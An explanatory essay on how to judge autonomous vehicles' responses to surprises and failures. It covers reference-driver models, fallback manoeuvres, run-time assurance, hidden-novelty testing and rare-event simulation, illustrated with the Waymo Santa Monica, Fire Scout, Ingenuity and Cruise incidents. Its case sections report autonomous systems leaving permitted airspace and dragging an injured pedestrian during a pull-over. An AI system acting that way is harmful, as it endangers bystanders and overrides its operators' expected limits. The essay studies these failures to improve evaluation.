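The method starts from what the driver would have expected before anything went wrong, such as that the cyclist would carry straight on. The analyst marks the moment when the scene first contradicts that expectation, then the moment when there is enough evidence for an attentive person to see that a collision is coming. The two marks are close together if a child runs out from behind a van, but may be a second or more apart for the drifting cyclist.

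Next, the analyst converts that interval into a response time. Engström and colleagues fitted this conversion to drivers' reactions in crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded volunteers in their own cars. The response time, counted from the first mark, is longer when the danger takes longer to become clear, because the model driver is in effect reacting to surprise.

Once the response time has passed, the model driver brakes, steers or does both. If the driver brakes, the deceleration rises over a short period to a maximum and stays there until the car stops or hits something. The analyst applies this response in a reconstruction of the event to find the speed at impact.

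Small differences in response time can greatly change the severity of a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph) when a pedestrian appears 14 metres ahead. The driver responds after 0.9 seconds, and the braking builds up evenly over half a second to 7 m/s². The car covers 9 metres before the brakes begin to act and another 4.7 metres while the braking builds. That leaves 0.3 metres for full braking, and the car hits the pedestrian at 8.0 metres per second. If the driver responds after 0.6 seconds instead, 3.3 metres are left for full braking and the impact speed is 4.7 metres per second. Responding 0.3 seconds sooner removes about two-thirds of the impact energy.

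NIEON is a demanding comparison because it models a driver who never looks away from the road. In simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes, Scanlon and colleagues found that the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions when responding to someone else's mistake, while Waymo's software avoided 75%. The model reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84% and the software by 93%. The set of crashes was small, and Waymo built the model, the software and the simulation, so outside replication would be useful.

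The name also shows that the model leaves out parts of safe driving other than sobriety and attention. A sober driver who watches the road constantly can still be going too fast for the street.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo reported that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

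Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 6 mph has 36/196, or about 18%, of the energy it would have at 14 mph. That is a large difference for a child. If both cars braked equally hard, at 7 m/s², the entire difference would come from Waymo's software starting to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner.

The comparison appears to start the model driver at the same 17 mph, but a careful driver who saw a school, other children and a row of double-parked cars might well have slowed down before anyone ran out. NHTSA opened an investigation within days and asked whether the car had exercised appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. The agency also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

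A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed could matter. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s² from the instant they respond, and the model driver responds after 0.8 seconds (both figures are invented), then the reported speeds are possible only if the child appeared about 7.4 metres ahead and Waymo's software responded after about half a second.

| Approach speed | Who responds | Result |
|---|---|---|
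| 17 mph | Model driver | Hits at 14 mph |
| 17 mph | Waymo's software | Hits at 6 mph |
| 14 mph | Model driver | Hits at about 5 mph |
| 14 mph | Waymo's software | Stops about 1.5 metres short |
| 12 mph | Model driver | Stops about 1 metre short |

On these assumptions, a human who had slowed by 3 mph beforehand would have done about as well as the robotaxi did with its faster reactions. If the model driver's response time were between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds, the 5 mph in the table would range from about 3 to 7 mph, but the driver approaching at 12 mph would still stop in time. The child was also moving, and might have been out of the way before a slower car arrived.

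Waymo first replied publicly that the child came suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and that the software detected the child at once and braked hard. The company presented the gap between 14 and 6 mph as evidence that its cars improve safety. This is a good defense of how the car reacted once the child was visible, but it doesn't address whether 17 mph was the right speed for that street at that hour.

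A response that is much better than the model driver's may still fail the written European rule, although that rule doesn't apply in California. The 2022 text requires a speed reduction of 20 km/h for a hidden pedestrian. A drop from 17 to 6 mph is slightly too small, at 17.7 km/h, but the lower speed was given as "under 6 mph", so the actual reduction may have been enough. The model driver's reduction of less than 5 km/h falls far short of the requirement.

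Comparing only the reactions has some merit. Investigators can work out roughly when a child became visible, but careful drivers don't agree on one correct speed past a school, and a car that crawls past every parked SUV will hold up traffic and perhaps provoke risky overtaking. Still, a comparison that accepts whatever speed the robotaxi had chosen can't show that the speed was careful. Waymo could start the model driver half a minute earlier, at a speed taken from attentive drivers on the same street at drop-off time. The result would depend on which drivers Waymo selected, but a regulator could at least see and dispute the selection.

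### Ratings by human judges

Researchers can also ask careful people what they think of a response. Runsheng Xu and colleagues at Waymo (2025) did so on a large scale in *WOD-E2E*, a public dataset for testing driving software that plans a path directly from camera images. It contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours of driving, chosen for situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving.

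Such software is usually scored by how far its planned path lies from the recorded driver's path. This works poorly in unusual scenes, because there may be several good ways round an obstacle and the driver took only one. Xu and colleagues therefore had human raters score three possible paths at a critical moment in each scene, on a scale from 0 to 10. The software under test then plans a path for the next five seconds. If this path stays close enough to one of the three, it gets that path's score. At higher speeds, "close enough" means within about 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and the limits are tighter at low speed. Outside these limits the score falls steeply, to a minimum of 4.

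Suppose a ladder falls off a truck ahead, and the raters give 8 for braking in the lane, 6 for moving left and 2 for driving on. One program brakes and scores 8. Another moves right, onto an empty hard shoulder that none of the three rated paths used, and scores 4. A third makes the same move when a cyclist is on the shoulder and also scores 4, because the formula measures distance from the rated paths and takes no account of the cyclist. The method is therefore good at recognising responses that somebody has already thought of, but it gives a new response a low score whether the response is good or bad. To find out which it is, an evaluator has to show that exact path to the raters.

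Judges also disagree, and an average can hide this. Suppose ten people rate three responses to a mattress on a freeway. Five give 9 to a hard stop and 3 to a quick lane change, because they worry most about the car in the next lane. The other five worry most about a collision from behind and give the opposite scores, so both responses average 6. A slow drift towards the shoulder also averages 6, because everyone gives it 6, though nobody thinks it is the best choice.

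Whether more judges would help depends on why they disagree. An evaluator can find out by showing the same judges the same scene a few weeks later. If their scores change a lot, the disagreement is mostly noise, and averaging over more people will reduce it. If each judge gives nearly the same score again, they disagree about which risk matters more, and adding judges would only measure the split more precisely. In that case, either both responses are acceptable or someone with the authority has to choose between the risks.

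Judges should also see only what the vehicle could have known at the time. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed that people rate the same decision as better when it happens to turn out well. Someone who has watched the child get up and walk away will probably rate the car's response higher than someone whose video stops when the brakes come on.

### The purpose the operator had in mind

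Evaluators can't use a reference driver to judge vehicles that do work no person has ever done from the driver's seat, such as exploring Mars. For these vehicles, the most natural standard is often whether the response served the purpose of the mission.

A drone is carrying a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. A motor temperature warning comes on 90 seconds before it arrives, and the manual's rule is to land at once. But the motor would probably last another five minutes, and the route crosses empty fields. Landing would defeat the purpose of the flight, so most people would want the drone to carry on. If it were carrying a pair of shoes, the same warning would be a good reason to land. The appropriate response differs because the operator is trying to achieve something different, even though the drone and its surroundings are the same.

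To use this standard, an evaluator has to know the operator's purpose in some detail, and operators seldom write that detail down. The instruction "Map this square of seabed" doesn't specify whether to abandon a corner to save the vehicle. Judging by purpose also ignores bystanders unless the operator cares about them. If a robotaxi company's purpose is to get passengers to their destinations, driving faster past a school serves it better. It therefore makes sense to first rule out responses that put other people at unreasonable risk, then use purpose to choose among the rest.

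Military rules rely on purpose more openly. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires testing to ensure that autonomous weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The standard is what the commander and operator anticipated and intended, whereas the UN's road rules use an outside driver whom the manufacturer is supposed to match.

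This brings appropriateness close to matching expectations, but a response can match expectations and still be wrong. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, to destroy enemy air-defence radars. It finds a radar of the right type and attacks, as its operator expected, but the radar now guides civilian flights at an airfield that reopened that morning. The directive partly covers such cases by separately requiring the people who use these weapons to exercise appropriate care and obey the law of war. For events that nobody anticipated, it also requires the weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing.

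## What should a vehicle do when it is outside what it was designed for?

A fallback is whatever an unmanned vehicle does when it can no longer carry on with its task as planned. A robotaxi may pull over, a drone may fly home, and a weapon may break off an attack it can't finish within its limits. For road vehicles, fallback aims at the minimal risk condition, usually a stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN experts discussing such manoeuvres in 2020 preferred "minimal" to "minimum", partly because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions. The least risky stop available on a freeway may still be fairly dangerous.

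### From the trigger to the final state

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires a fallback in three main cases: after a crash, at the limits of the conditions the car was designed for, and after a failure that leaves the software unable to drive. After a smaller fault, the car only has to respond safely, so it may keep driving. A British paper for the UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, adds two more cases, a remote command that switches the automation off and, in cars with someone aboard who can drive, that person's failure to take over.

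A trigger comes in time if the vehicle can still reach a safe final state before the danger reaches it. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards thick fog that lies outside its envelope. Under the European regulation, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres. If the software recognises the fog from 300 metres away, the car can stop before reaching it, but only on the freeway, which is a poor final state. To reach a good one by leaving at the last exit, 1.5 kilometres before the fog, the software has to recognise the fog at least 50 seconds before the car would reach it. The regulation requires the software to anticipate leaving its envelope, so an evaluator could fairly ask why it didn't use a weather report.

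A trigger can also be too sensitive. A car that leaves the freeway for every patch of mist is of little use, and so is a survey vehicle that surfaces at every thruster alarm.

Next comes the choice of response. No response on the usual list is safe everywhere:

| Response | Suits | Makes things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced ability | A submersible with one dead thruster in open water | When the fault is spreading |
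| Slow down | An unclear object far ahead on a quiet street | In fast traffic, with a truck close behind |
| Stop | A rover on level ground | On a railway crossing |
| Return home | A drone with a lost link and plenty of battery | In a strong headwind |
| Land | Over empty fields | Over a motorway |
| Surface | In open sea | Under ice or a ship's hull |

A drone loses its link 4.8 kilometres from home with nine minutes of battery left. It flies at 15 metres per second, but a headwind of 7 metres per second cuts its ground speed to 8, so the trip home would take ten minutes. If it follows a rule to return home, it will come down about 480 metres short, on whatever is there. With a tailwind of the same strength, the trip would take less than four minutes. An evaluator should judge the decision to return against the other responses open to the vehicle at that moment.

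The manoeuvre has to stay within the abilities the vehicle has left, and other people need some warning of it. The European regulation requires the car to allow for damaged brakes or steering and to signal that it is about to stop. BSI's *ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems* describes a planned standard that classifies these manoeuvres and covers two simple ones, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. In a straight stop, the car brakes but does not steer to follow its lane. A car with failed cameras may be able to do only this, which is fine on a straight road. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop. On a bend with a radius of 300 metres, it ends up about 4 metres off the line of its lane, which is more than a lane's width.

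The most important test is whether the vehicle's final state is safe where it ends up, because it may be there for an hour. A hovering drone hasn't reached a final state, because its battery is running down. For cars, the European regulation calls for a standstill "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. The UN rules are looser. According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they specify when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", their name for the minimal risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

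To score a stopping place, an evaluator can list the places the vehicle could have reached with the abilities it had left, then ask how much worse the chosen one was than the best of them. If a car stops on a railway crossing with 20 metres of clear road beyond it, that is a bad result even if no train comes. If its brakes have locked, the crossing may have been the only place it could reach, and the criticism then applies to what triggered the stop. The number of vehicles also matters. One robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic light is a nuisance, but during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, many Waymo cars stalled at once and blocked traffic.

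A stop also has to be safe for passengers, because one that protects other traffic can leave someone standing on a freeway shoulder at night. The European regulation requires the manufacturer to give passengers a way out of a stopped vehicle in an emergency and, if the safety concept includes a remote operator, a way to call that operator.

Under the European regulation, a vehicle that has stopped may leave only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. An operator can also request that a stopped car move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. A British list of problems with the UN rules, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the lack of provisions for restarting the automation once a fault has cleared.

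### Fixed responses and adaptive ones

Designers disagree about how much of the response should be left to the software. The clearest example of a response fixed in advance is the lost-link procedure, which an aircraft follows when it loses the communication link with its operator. The aircraft typically waits a set time in case the link returns, climbs to a set height, flies a set route to a holding point and, if the link is still down, lands at a set place. In the United States it also sets its transponder, the radio that identifies it to air traffic control, to code 7400, which means "lost link".

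Predictability matters most when the operator has lost contact with the aircraft and can't check what it will do next. Controllers have to move other traffic out of its way, which they can do only if they know its route. Fixed responses are also easier to certify. An examiner can fly one lost-link route in calm air, in strong wind and with a weak battery, and learn most of what there is to know about it. If the software instead chooses its response based on ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 combinations to check, and someone still has to judge whether those ten conditions are enough.

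The argument for adaptive responses is that designers write fixed responses with certain situations in mind, and an unforeseen event is by definition not one of them. For example, a drone could follow its manual exactly and still hover for thirty seconds in the path of a swinging crane.

As a compromise between these positions, an operator could load three approved landing sites before each flight and let the software pick one based on wind and battery. She would then have three places to look for the drone instead of one, and an examiner could check all three. This solves the headwind problem if one of the sites is close enough. The swinging crane is harder because the drone has to react within seconds, and a list of landing sites doesn't cover that reaction.

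Marron and colleagues propose giving software general rules for situations it was not designed for, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for that vehicle. A car on a highway would reduce speed, while a delivery robot in a factory might stop at once. Likewise, getting away from danger might mean making a U-turn in a city street but reversing on a factory floor. The rule itself stays the same and is short enough for an operator to remember.

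Several of their other principles concern how the vehicle monitors itself. It should detect when it has been in the same state before, unlike a fly that keeps hitting a window, and it should confirm that its parts work before it needs them. They give the example of an MIT robot that fell at a 2015 robotics contest when it tried to step out of a vehicle that was still moving. If the robot had sensed the vehicle's motion or its own shaking, it might not have fallen.

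The paper also suggests that a vehicle investigate what it doesn't recognise. A factory robot that finds a large object in its way could look up the image, nudge the object gently, and push it aside if it is an empty box. A car could copy other drivers, for example by joining a long queue in the next lane when its own lane is suspiciously empty. Both ideas are obviously risky, since the object might be a person under a tarpaulin and a line of cars can follow its leader into a flooded underpass. The paper recommends copying only "when appropriate", which leaves whoever writes the software to make the difficult judgement of when that is.

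Marron and colleagues call the list preliminary. They compiled it from discussions with scientists and professionals and extended it after a student workshop. They report no experiment in which a vehicle built this way did better than another. Their opening example, the motorists who turned back from the tsunami, shows that people can respond well to a situation nobody had prepared them for, but it doesn't show that the same rules would work in software.

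### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance is a more established attempt to combine flexible software with a response that engineers can check. A controller that may be too complex to verify does the ordinary driving or flying, while a monitor tracks how close the vehicle is to a limit. When the vehicle gets near the limit, a much simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001, and the standards body ASTM has a standard, F3269, for using the approach in unmanned aircraft. Some crewed F-16 fighters have a similar system. If it predicts that the jet is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up without waiting for the pilot.

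The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. For a drone flying towards the edge of its permitted area, the switching distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a + m

where v is its speed, t is the delay in switching, a is the braking that the simple controller can rely on, and m is a margin for error in the measured position. At 12 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, braking of 4 m/s² and a margin of 5 metres, the drone has to switch 29 metres from the edge. It doesn't matter why the complex software was heading there. It could have a bug, or be reacting sensibly to a flock of birds, and the drone would still stop inside the line.

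This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the limits written into the monitor, and only under the assumed conditions. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs 30 metres instead of 24 to stop and crosses the line even if its position reading is perfect. A drone that stays inside its permitted area can still hit a crane. If a danger is missing from both the map and the monitor, run-time assurance will help only by luck.

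If the monitor's switching distance is set too long, the simple controller keeps interrupting good decisions, and the operator sees the vehicle stop for no apparent reason.

### The Fire Scout's missing procedure

On 2 August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, lost its link to its operators during a test flight in Maryland. It was programmed to return to the airfield if this happened, but it flew on for about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained the link from another control station and brought it back, and it landed safely. The Navy blamed a software problem for the helicopter's failure to follow the procedure.

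The flight ended well, but the helicopter did not turn round when everyone on the ground had reason to think it would. That was a serious failure, because a fixed response makes a vehicle predictable only if the response starts.

It isn't clear that adaptive software would have done better, because the procedure existed to handle exactly this event, a lost link. The most useful of Marron and colleagues' principles here is to confirm that a capability works before it is needed. A crew can cut the link on purpose, close to the airfield, and see whether the aircraft turns for home. This test catches simpler defects, but not those that appear only in rare states of the software.

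A separate monitor might have caught the rest. It could have the simple controller fly the aircraft home if the link has been down for a minute and the aircraft is still getting further from home. At 80 knots, a helicopter covers about a mile and a half in that minute, whereas the Fire Scout flew 23 miles. But the monitor and the simple controller would need their own route to the flight controls, because if they depended on the software that had failed, they could easily fail with it.

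### Ingenuity's sixth flight

Ingenuity, NASA's small Mars helicopter, had no operator who could step in, because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars. It estimated its motion from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and corrected the estimate with pictures of the ground taken 30 times a second.

About 54 seconds into Ingenuity's sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, one of those pictures went missing. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, explained in a NASA post five days later that the bigger problem was that every later picture arrived with the wrong time attached. The software compared each picture with its estimate of where the helicopter had been at that time, and corrected for errors that didn't exist. Ingenuity swung back and forth for the rest of the flight, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees. It still landed within about 5 metres of its target.

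Grip gave two reasons. The engineers had designed the flight control system to stay stable despite large errors, including in timing. They had also programmed the software to stop using the camera in the last part of the descent, to keep its estimate of motion smooth. Once it did, the swinging stopped and the helicopter levelled out for touchdown.

No fallback was triggered. The software never identified the fault and carried on with its normal plan, so it would score badly on detection. The vehicle survived because of two decisions made long before the flight, neither of which depended on anyone having foreseen this particular glitch. That weakens the argument that only adaptive software can deal with unlisted events, because a generous margin can cover a whole class of faults without the vehicle detecting any of them.

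When the software stopped using the camera, it moved from a complicated source of information to a simpler one, as run-time assurance does. But it switched at a set phase of the flight, not because a monitor had found a problem. Switching earlier might have been worse, because the simpler method was accurate enough for the landing but probably not for the rest of the flight. If an accelerometer reads wrong by 0.01 m/s² (an invented figure), the estimated position is off by about 12 centimetres after 5 seconds and by 32 metres after 80.

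On Mars, margins added weight and reduced performance, and a timing error several times larger could have used up the margin.

### The Cruise pull-over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

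Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. It was programmed to pull out of traffic after such an impact. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

The software triggered the manoeuvre promptly here, and the manoeuvre would have been sensible after a scraped door, because cities don't want damaged cars blocking traffic. San Francisco's fire department had already complained about stalled robotaxis. The failure was in the choice of manoeuvre, which depended entirely on how the software classified what the car had hit.

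The rule "When you cannot understand what is happening, slow down" would have helped only if the software had detected that it didn't understand. Instead, it had reached a definite but wrong answer. The approach of Marron and colleagues suits this case better. They define an object as unexpected if the system has no concept for it, or has the concept but can't connect the object with it at the time. The pedestrian under the car fits the second part. They also recommend recording the properties of objects the software can't classify, because otherwise it may drop those objects altogether. A record of "something soft and unidentified, touching the car" should have been enough to keep the car still.

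Run-time assurance would have worked only if the monitor enforced a suitable limit, such as no movement after a collision until the sensors have accounted for whatever the car hit. That rule is simple to check and sounds right for a city street, but staying put on a freeway at night could get the passengers killed, so the limit would have to vary with the place. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 to 100 million miles.

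The European Commission's regulation might not have prevented the dragging, had it applied. After an accident, it requires the software to aim to stop the vehicle and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It then bans a return to normal operation until a person or system has confirmed that the vehicle is safe. Pulling over is arguably part of the manoeuvre, in which case the ban wouldn't cover it. The regulation's general duty to give the highest priority to protecting human life is a better basis for objecting to the pull-over, but it doesn't specify when a vehicle should stay still.

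None of these cases shows an adaptive fallback succeeding where a fixed one failed. Three cases can't settle the dispute, but for now the argument for adaptive responses is based more on reasoning about events nobody listed in advance than on a record of handling them. The cases better support combining fixed responses that crews test regularly, wide margins, and a rule against moving when the software can't account for what the vehicle has just touched.

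### Stops in unsafe places and the UN reporting rules

The Cruise car did come to rest, and that raises a problem for the UN rules, which rely heavily on what manufacturers report after release. Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. SAE submitted a paper on this requirement on 26 April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, SAE pointed out that the text doesn't require a report when a car reaches the condition but conflicts occur along the way, or when it reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define.

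Suppose a robotaxi loses a sensor and stops on a railway crossing with its parking brake on. A tow truck removes it six minutes before the next train. The car reached a full stop and nobody was hurt, so the manufacturer has nothing to report under this item. Other items could still require it to report a collision or an injury, and presumably would have covered the Cruise crash.

SAE may not have meant this as a criticism. Its revision kept the four existing descriptions of when to report, so it may have been arguing that manufacturers needn't report such stops. Either way, the regulator doesn't hear about the railway crossing. SAE was stricter about the stop itself in another paper of the same date, which argued that after leaving the envelope every car must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not it has a person ready to take over (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance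 and interpretation*, 2026).

There is no sign that the working group settled the reporting question. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Wrap-up of the 20th (April 2026) session* lists requirements for the mitigated risk condition among the subjects discussed but gives no outcome. The group's status report, also on GlobalAutoRegs, names three accepted proposals for minor amendments. SAE's paper isn't among them, though that doesn't prove the group rejected it. Experts also recommended leaving out an explanation of how fallback should differ between cars with and without a person ready to take over, because the group hadn't fully explored the matter. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* records that a final set of amendments in June, shortly before the vote, changed the fallback requirements, but it doesn't describe the changes.

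Britain's paper for the October session still left open how to define the condition and what duties the manufacturer has once a car has reached it. Regulators in Europe have another way to find bad stops. The 2022 regulation makes each car record when and why it began a minimal risk manoeuvre and the coordinates where it reached the final state, so an official with access to those records could map the stops and look for any at railway crossings.

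## How can a vehicle be tested on events that nobody has listed?

A map of bad stops shows only where vehicles have already failed. Finding such weaknesses before release is harder because someone must first list the scenarios to test, and developers who see the list can prepare for them.

Testers can keep the scenario secret from the developers. They can also fill a simulated town with traffic and wait for dangerous situations that nobody scripted, or disable part of the vehicle and see how it responds.

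### Changing the world without telling the developers

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, relied on secrecy in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's two groups of participants. One built generators that changed simulated worlds, and the other built agents, or software players, that had to detect the changes and deal with them. A change counted as a novelty if it broke an assumption in the agent's model of the world, whether or not anyone had stated it.

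Several of these worlds were games. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a Monopoly simulator in which a team independent of the agents' developers can make changes such as adding dice or shuffling the squares on the board.

A trial starts with ordinary tasks. After a random number of them, the testers change the environment, and the change lasts until the trial ends. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) sets out the programme's standard measures of detection, adds measures of performance, and applies them to a version of the video game Angry Birds.

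Suppose testers run five trials with a delivery drone in a simulator. At some point in each trial, they double the length of the cable the drone uses to lower its parcels, so the parcels start to swing. The drone then makes ten more deliveries.

| Trial | False alarm before the change | First detection after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2nd delivery |
| 2 | No | 6th delivery |
| 3 | Yes | 1st delivery |
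| 4 | No | Never |
| 5 | No | 4th delivery |

A trial counts as correctly detected if it has no false alarm before the change and at least one detection after it. Trials 1, 2 and 5 qualify, so the drone scores 60%. Trial 3 doesn't, because software that raises alarms at random would sometimes appear to detect a change at once.

Detection delay is the average number of tasks the agent needs to detect the change, including the task in which it detects it. Like the average detection time for faults, it covers only the trials in which the agent correctly detects the change, so here it is (2 + 6 + 4) / 3 = 4 deliveries.

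The area under the success curve measures how well the agent performs after the change, whether or not it detected anything:

AUS = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tasks after the change, and sᵢ is the share of trials in which the agent passes the i-th of them. If a drone fails the first four deliveries in every trial and completes the other six, its score is 0.6. A drone that completes each of the ten deliveries in 60% of trials also scores 0.6. To distinguish the two, Gamage and colleagues also report the pass rate over the last few tasks, which would be 100% for the first drone and 60% for the second.

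For a vehicle, the most important measure is probably s₁, the pass rate on the first task after the change. A game-playing agent can lose four games while it adapts and then play a fifth, but a drone that needs four deliveries to learn about a swinging parcel may hit a window on the first. An evaluator who applies these measures to vehicles should therefore report s₁ separately.

### Detection without success, and success without detection

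An agent that detects changes well doesn't necessarily perform well after them. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report an independent evaluation of their Monopoly agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. Each trial was 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluators introduced one change during each trial and never told the developers which changes were possible.

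| Hidden change | Trials correctly detected | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| New types of property or action (hard) | 48% | 29% |
| Properties moved, or put in different colour sets (hard) | 32% | 82% |
| Different rents or mortgage rates (medium) | 90% | 94% |

With hard changes to the layout, the agent usually failed to detect the change correctly but won more games than in the ordinary version. With hard new types of property or action, it detected more changes and lost most of its games. The best rival detected only 24% of these new types but won 43% of its games.

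The figures of 48% and 24% would fit 12 and 6 trials out of 25. If the evaluators ran only about 25 trials of each kind, the difference between detection rates of 48% and 32% could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the difference between winning 29% and 82% of games.

The agent's design suggests how it could win without detecting a change. It valued each possible move using current facts about the game, such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, and read some of those facts directly from the board. An agent that looks up a property's location every turn can keep playing sensibly without reporting that the property has moved. Ingenuity coped in a similar way when it landed safely without identifying its timing fault.

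Some changes also make a task easier. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (Nikonova, Xue and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 changes to the Angry Birds game and found that one raised the agents' pass rate by 20 percentage points. A vehicle may therefore pass a hidden test just because the change was mild. The paper also tried to predict each change's difficulty beforehand by comparing the solutions that random players found with and without it. On average, the predictions picked out the hard changes but did little to separate medium from easy ones. The agents passed about 22% of the games with changes predicted to be hard, and 39% in each of the other two groups.

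The opposite danger is a test that no vehicle could pass. Gamage and colleagues checked for this by giving their tasks to people, who adapted better and faster than the programs. They also designed each task so that a program couldn't complete it without meeting the change, because a secret crane beside a drone's route doesn't test the drone if it never flies near the crane.

### Hidden tests for real vehicles

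The Monopoly results are five years old and come from a game in which mistakes injure no one. Researchers have since applied some of the approach to more realistic settings. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes how SAIL-ON participants used military simulators to generate series of battles containing new situations, to test mission-planning software.

An earlier driving benchmark, CARNOVEL, comes from *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). Researchers trained driving software on one simulated town and tested it on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that the town didn't have. They recorded accidents and traffic violations per kilometre, and checked whether the software was more uncertain in the scenes where these happened. Although the software hadn't been trained on roundabouts, they were hardly new to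 its developers, who could read the benchmark and add some to the training data.

DARPA also tried to limit what developers of physical vehicles knew about their tests in advance. Its Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme funded control software to help ground vehicles, ships and drones respond to events nobody predicted at design time. The software compares the vehicle's behaviour with a learned model and updates the controls when the two no longer match. According to the call for proposals, *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), a government team would run the tests and release details of each practice course only shortly beforehand, "to avoid training to the course". The test at the end of each phase could include challenges that hadn't appeared in practice.

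The secrecy was only partial. Developers knew to expect a course of about 10 by 20 metres, with slopes of up to 30%, sideways tilts of up to 35 degrees and surfaces such as sand and gravel. They could have built a rough copy in a car park from that information.

DARPA (2024) reported that LINC researchers then tested their software on small US Army robots, as stand-ins for larger vehicles, at Sandia National Laboratories' robotic vehicle range. *MAGIC-VFM* (2024) describes one set of tests in which the developers deliberately degraded the track of a tracked robot, and the controller adapted after a short disturbance. This result is closer to what a vehicle's owner needs to know than a win rate at Monopoly, but it was reported by the people who built the controller.

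Secrecy also causes more problems when more depends on the result. A company that fails a hidden test will want to know what the test was, both to fix the problem and to check that the test was fair. Once the testers explain, the scenario is no longer secret and they need a new one. A research agency can keep inventing changes for a few years, but a regulator that tests every robotaxi update would need a steady supply of them. They would all have to be about equally hard, or companies could reasonably complain that the result depended on which test they were given.

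### Making rare events common in a simulator

A simulator can produce situations that the testers did not think of. But dangerous moments are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as they are on the road, so a computer can simulate traffic for weeks without producing one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a way to speed this up. They start with simulated traffic in which each driver behaviour is about as common as in recorded data. They then make dangerous behaviour much more common, and use a statistical technique called importance sampling to correct for this when they count the crashes. They call the altered traffic the Naturalistic and Adversarial Driving Environment (NADE).

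Testers weight each simulated run by P / q, where P is the probability of the run's events in natural traffic and q is their probability in the altered traffic. Suppose the driver of a car alongside a robotaxi cuts in sharply once in 100,000 times, and the robotaxi crashes in a fifth of these cut-ins. If the testers raise that chance to 1 in 10, each run with a sharp cut-in gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001.

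| | Natural traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters simulated | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Sharp cut-ins | 10 | 100 |
| Crashes | 2 | 20 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Estimated crashes per million encounters | 2 | 2 |

Both columns give the same estimate, but the altered traffic produces it with a thousandth of the encounters. Its estimate is also more reliable because it comes from 20 crashes rather than two.

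If a run contains several altered moves, their weights multiply. Suppose the driver then brakes hard, which happens after 2% of natural cut-ins and 50% of altered ones. That step has a weight of 0.04 (2% divided by 50%), and the whole run has a weight of 0.000004.

The simulator also chooses which driver to alter. For each nearby vehicle, it multiplies the chance that a human driver would make each possible move by the chance that the move would lead to a crash, then adds up the results. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and the others keep driving naturally.

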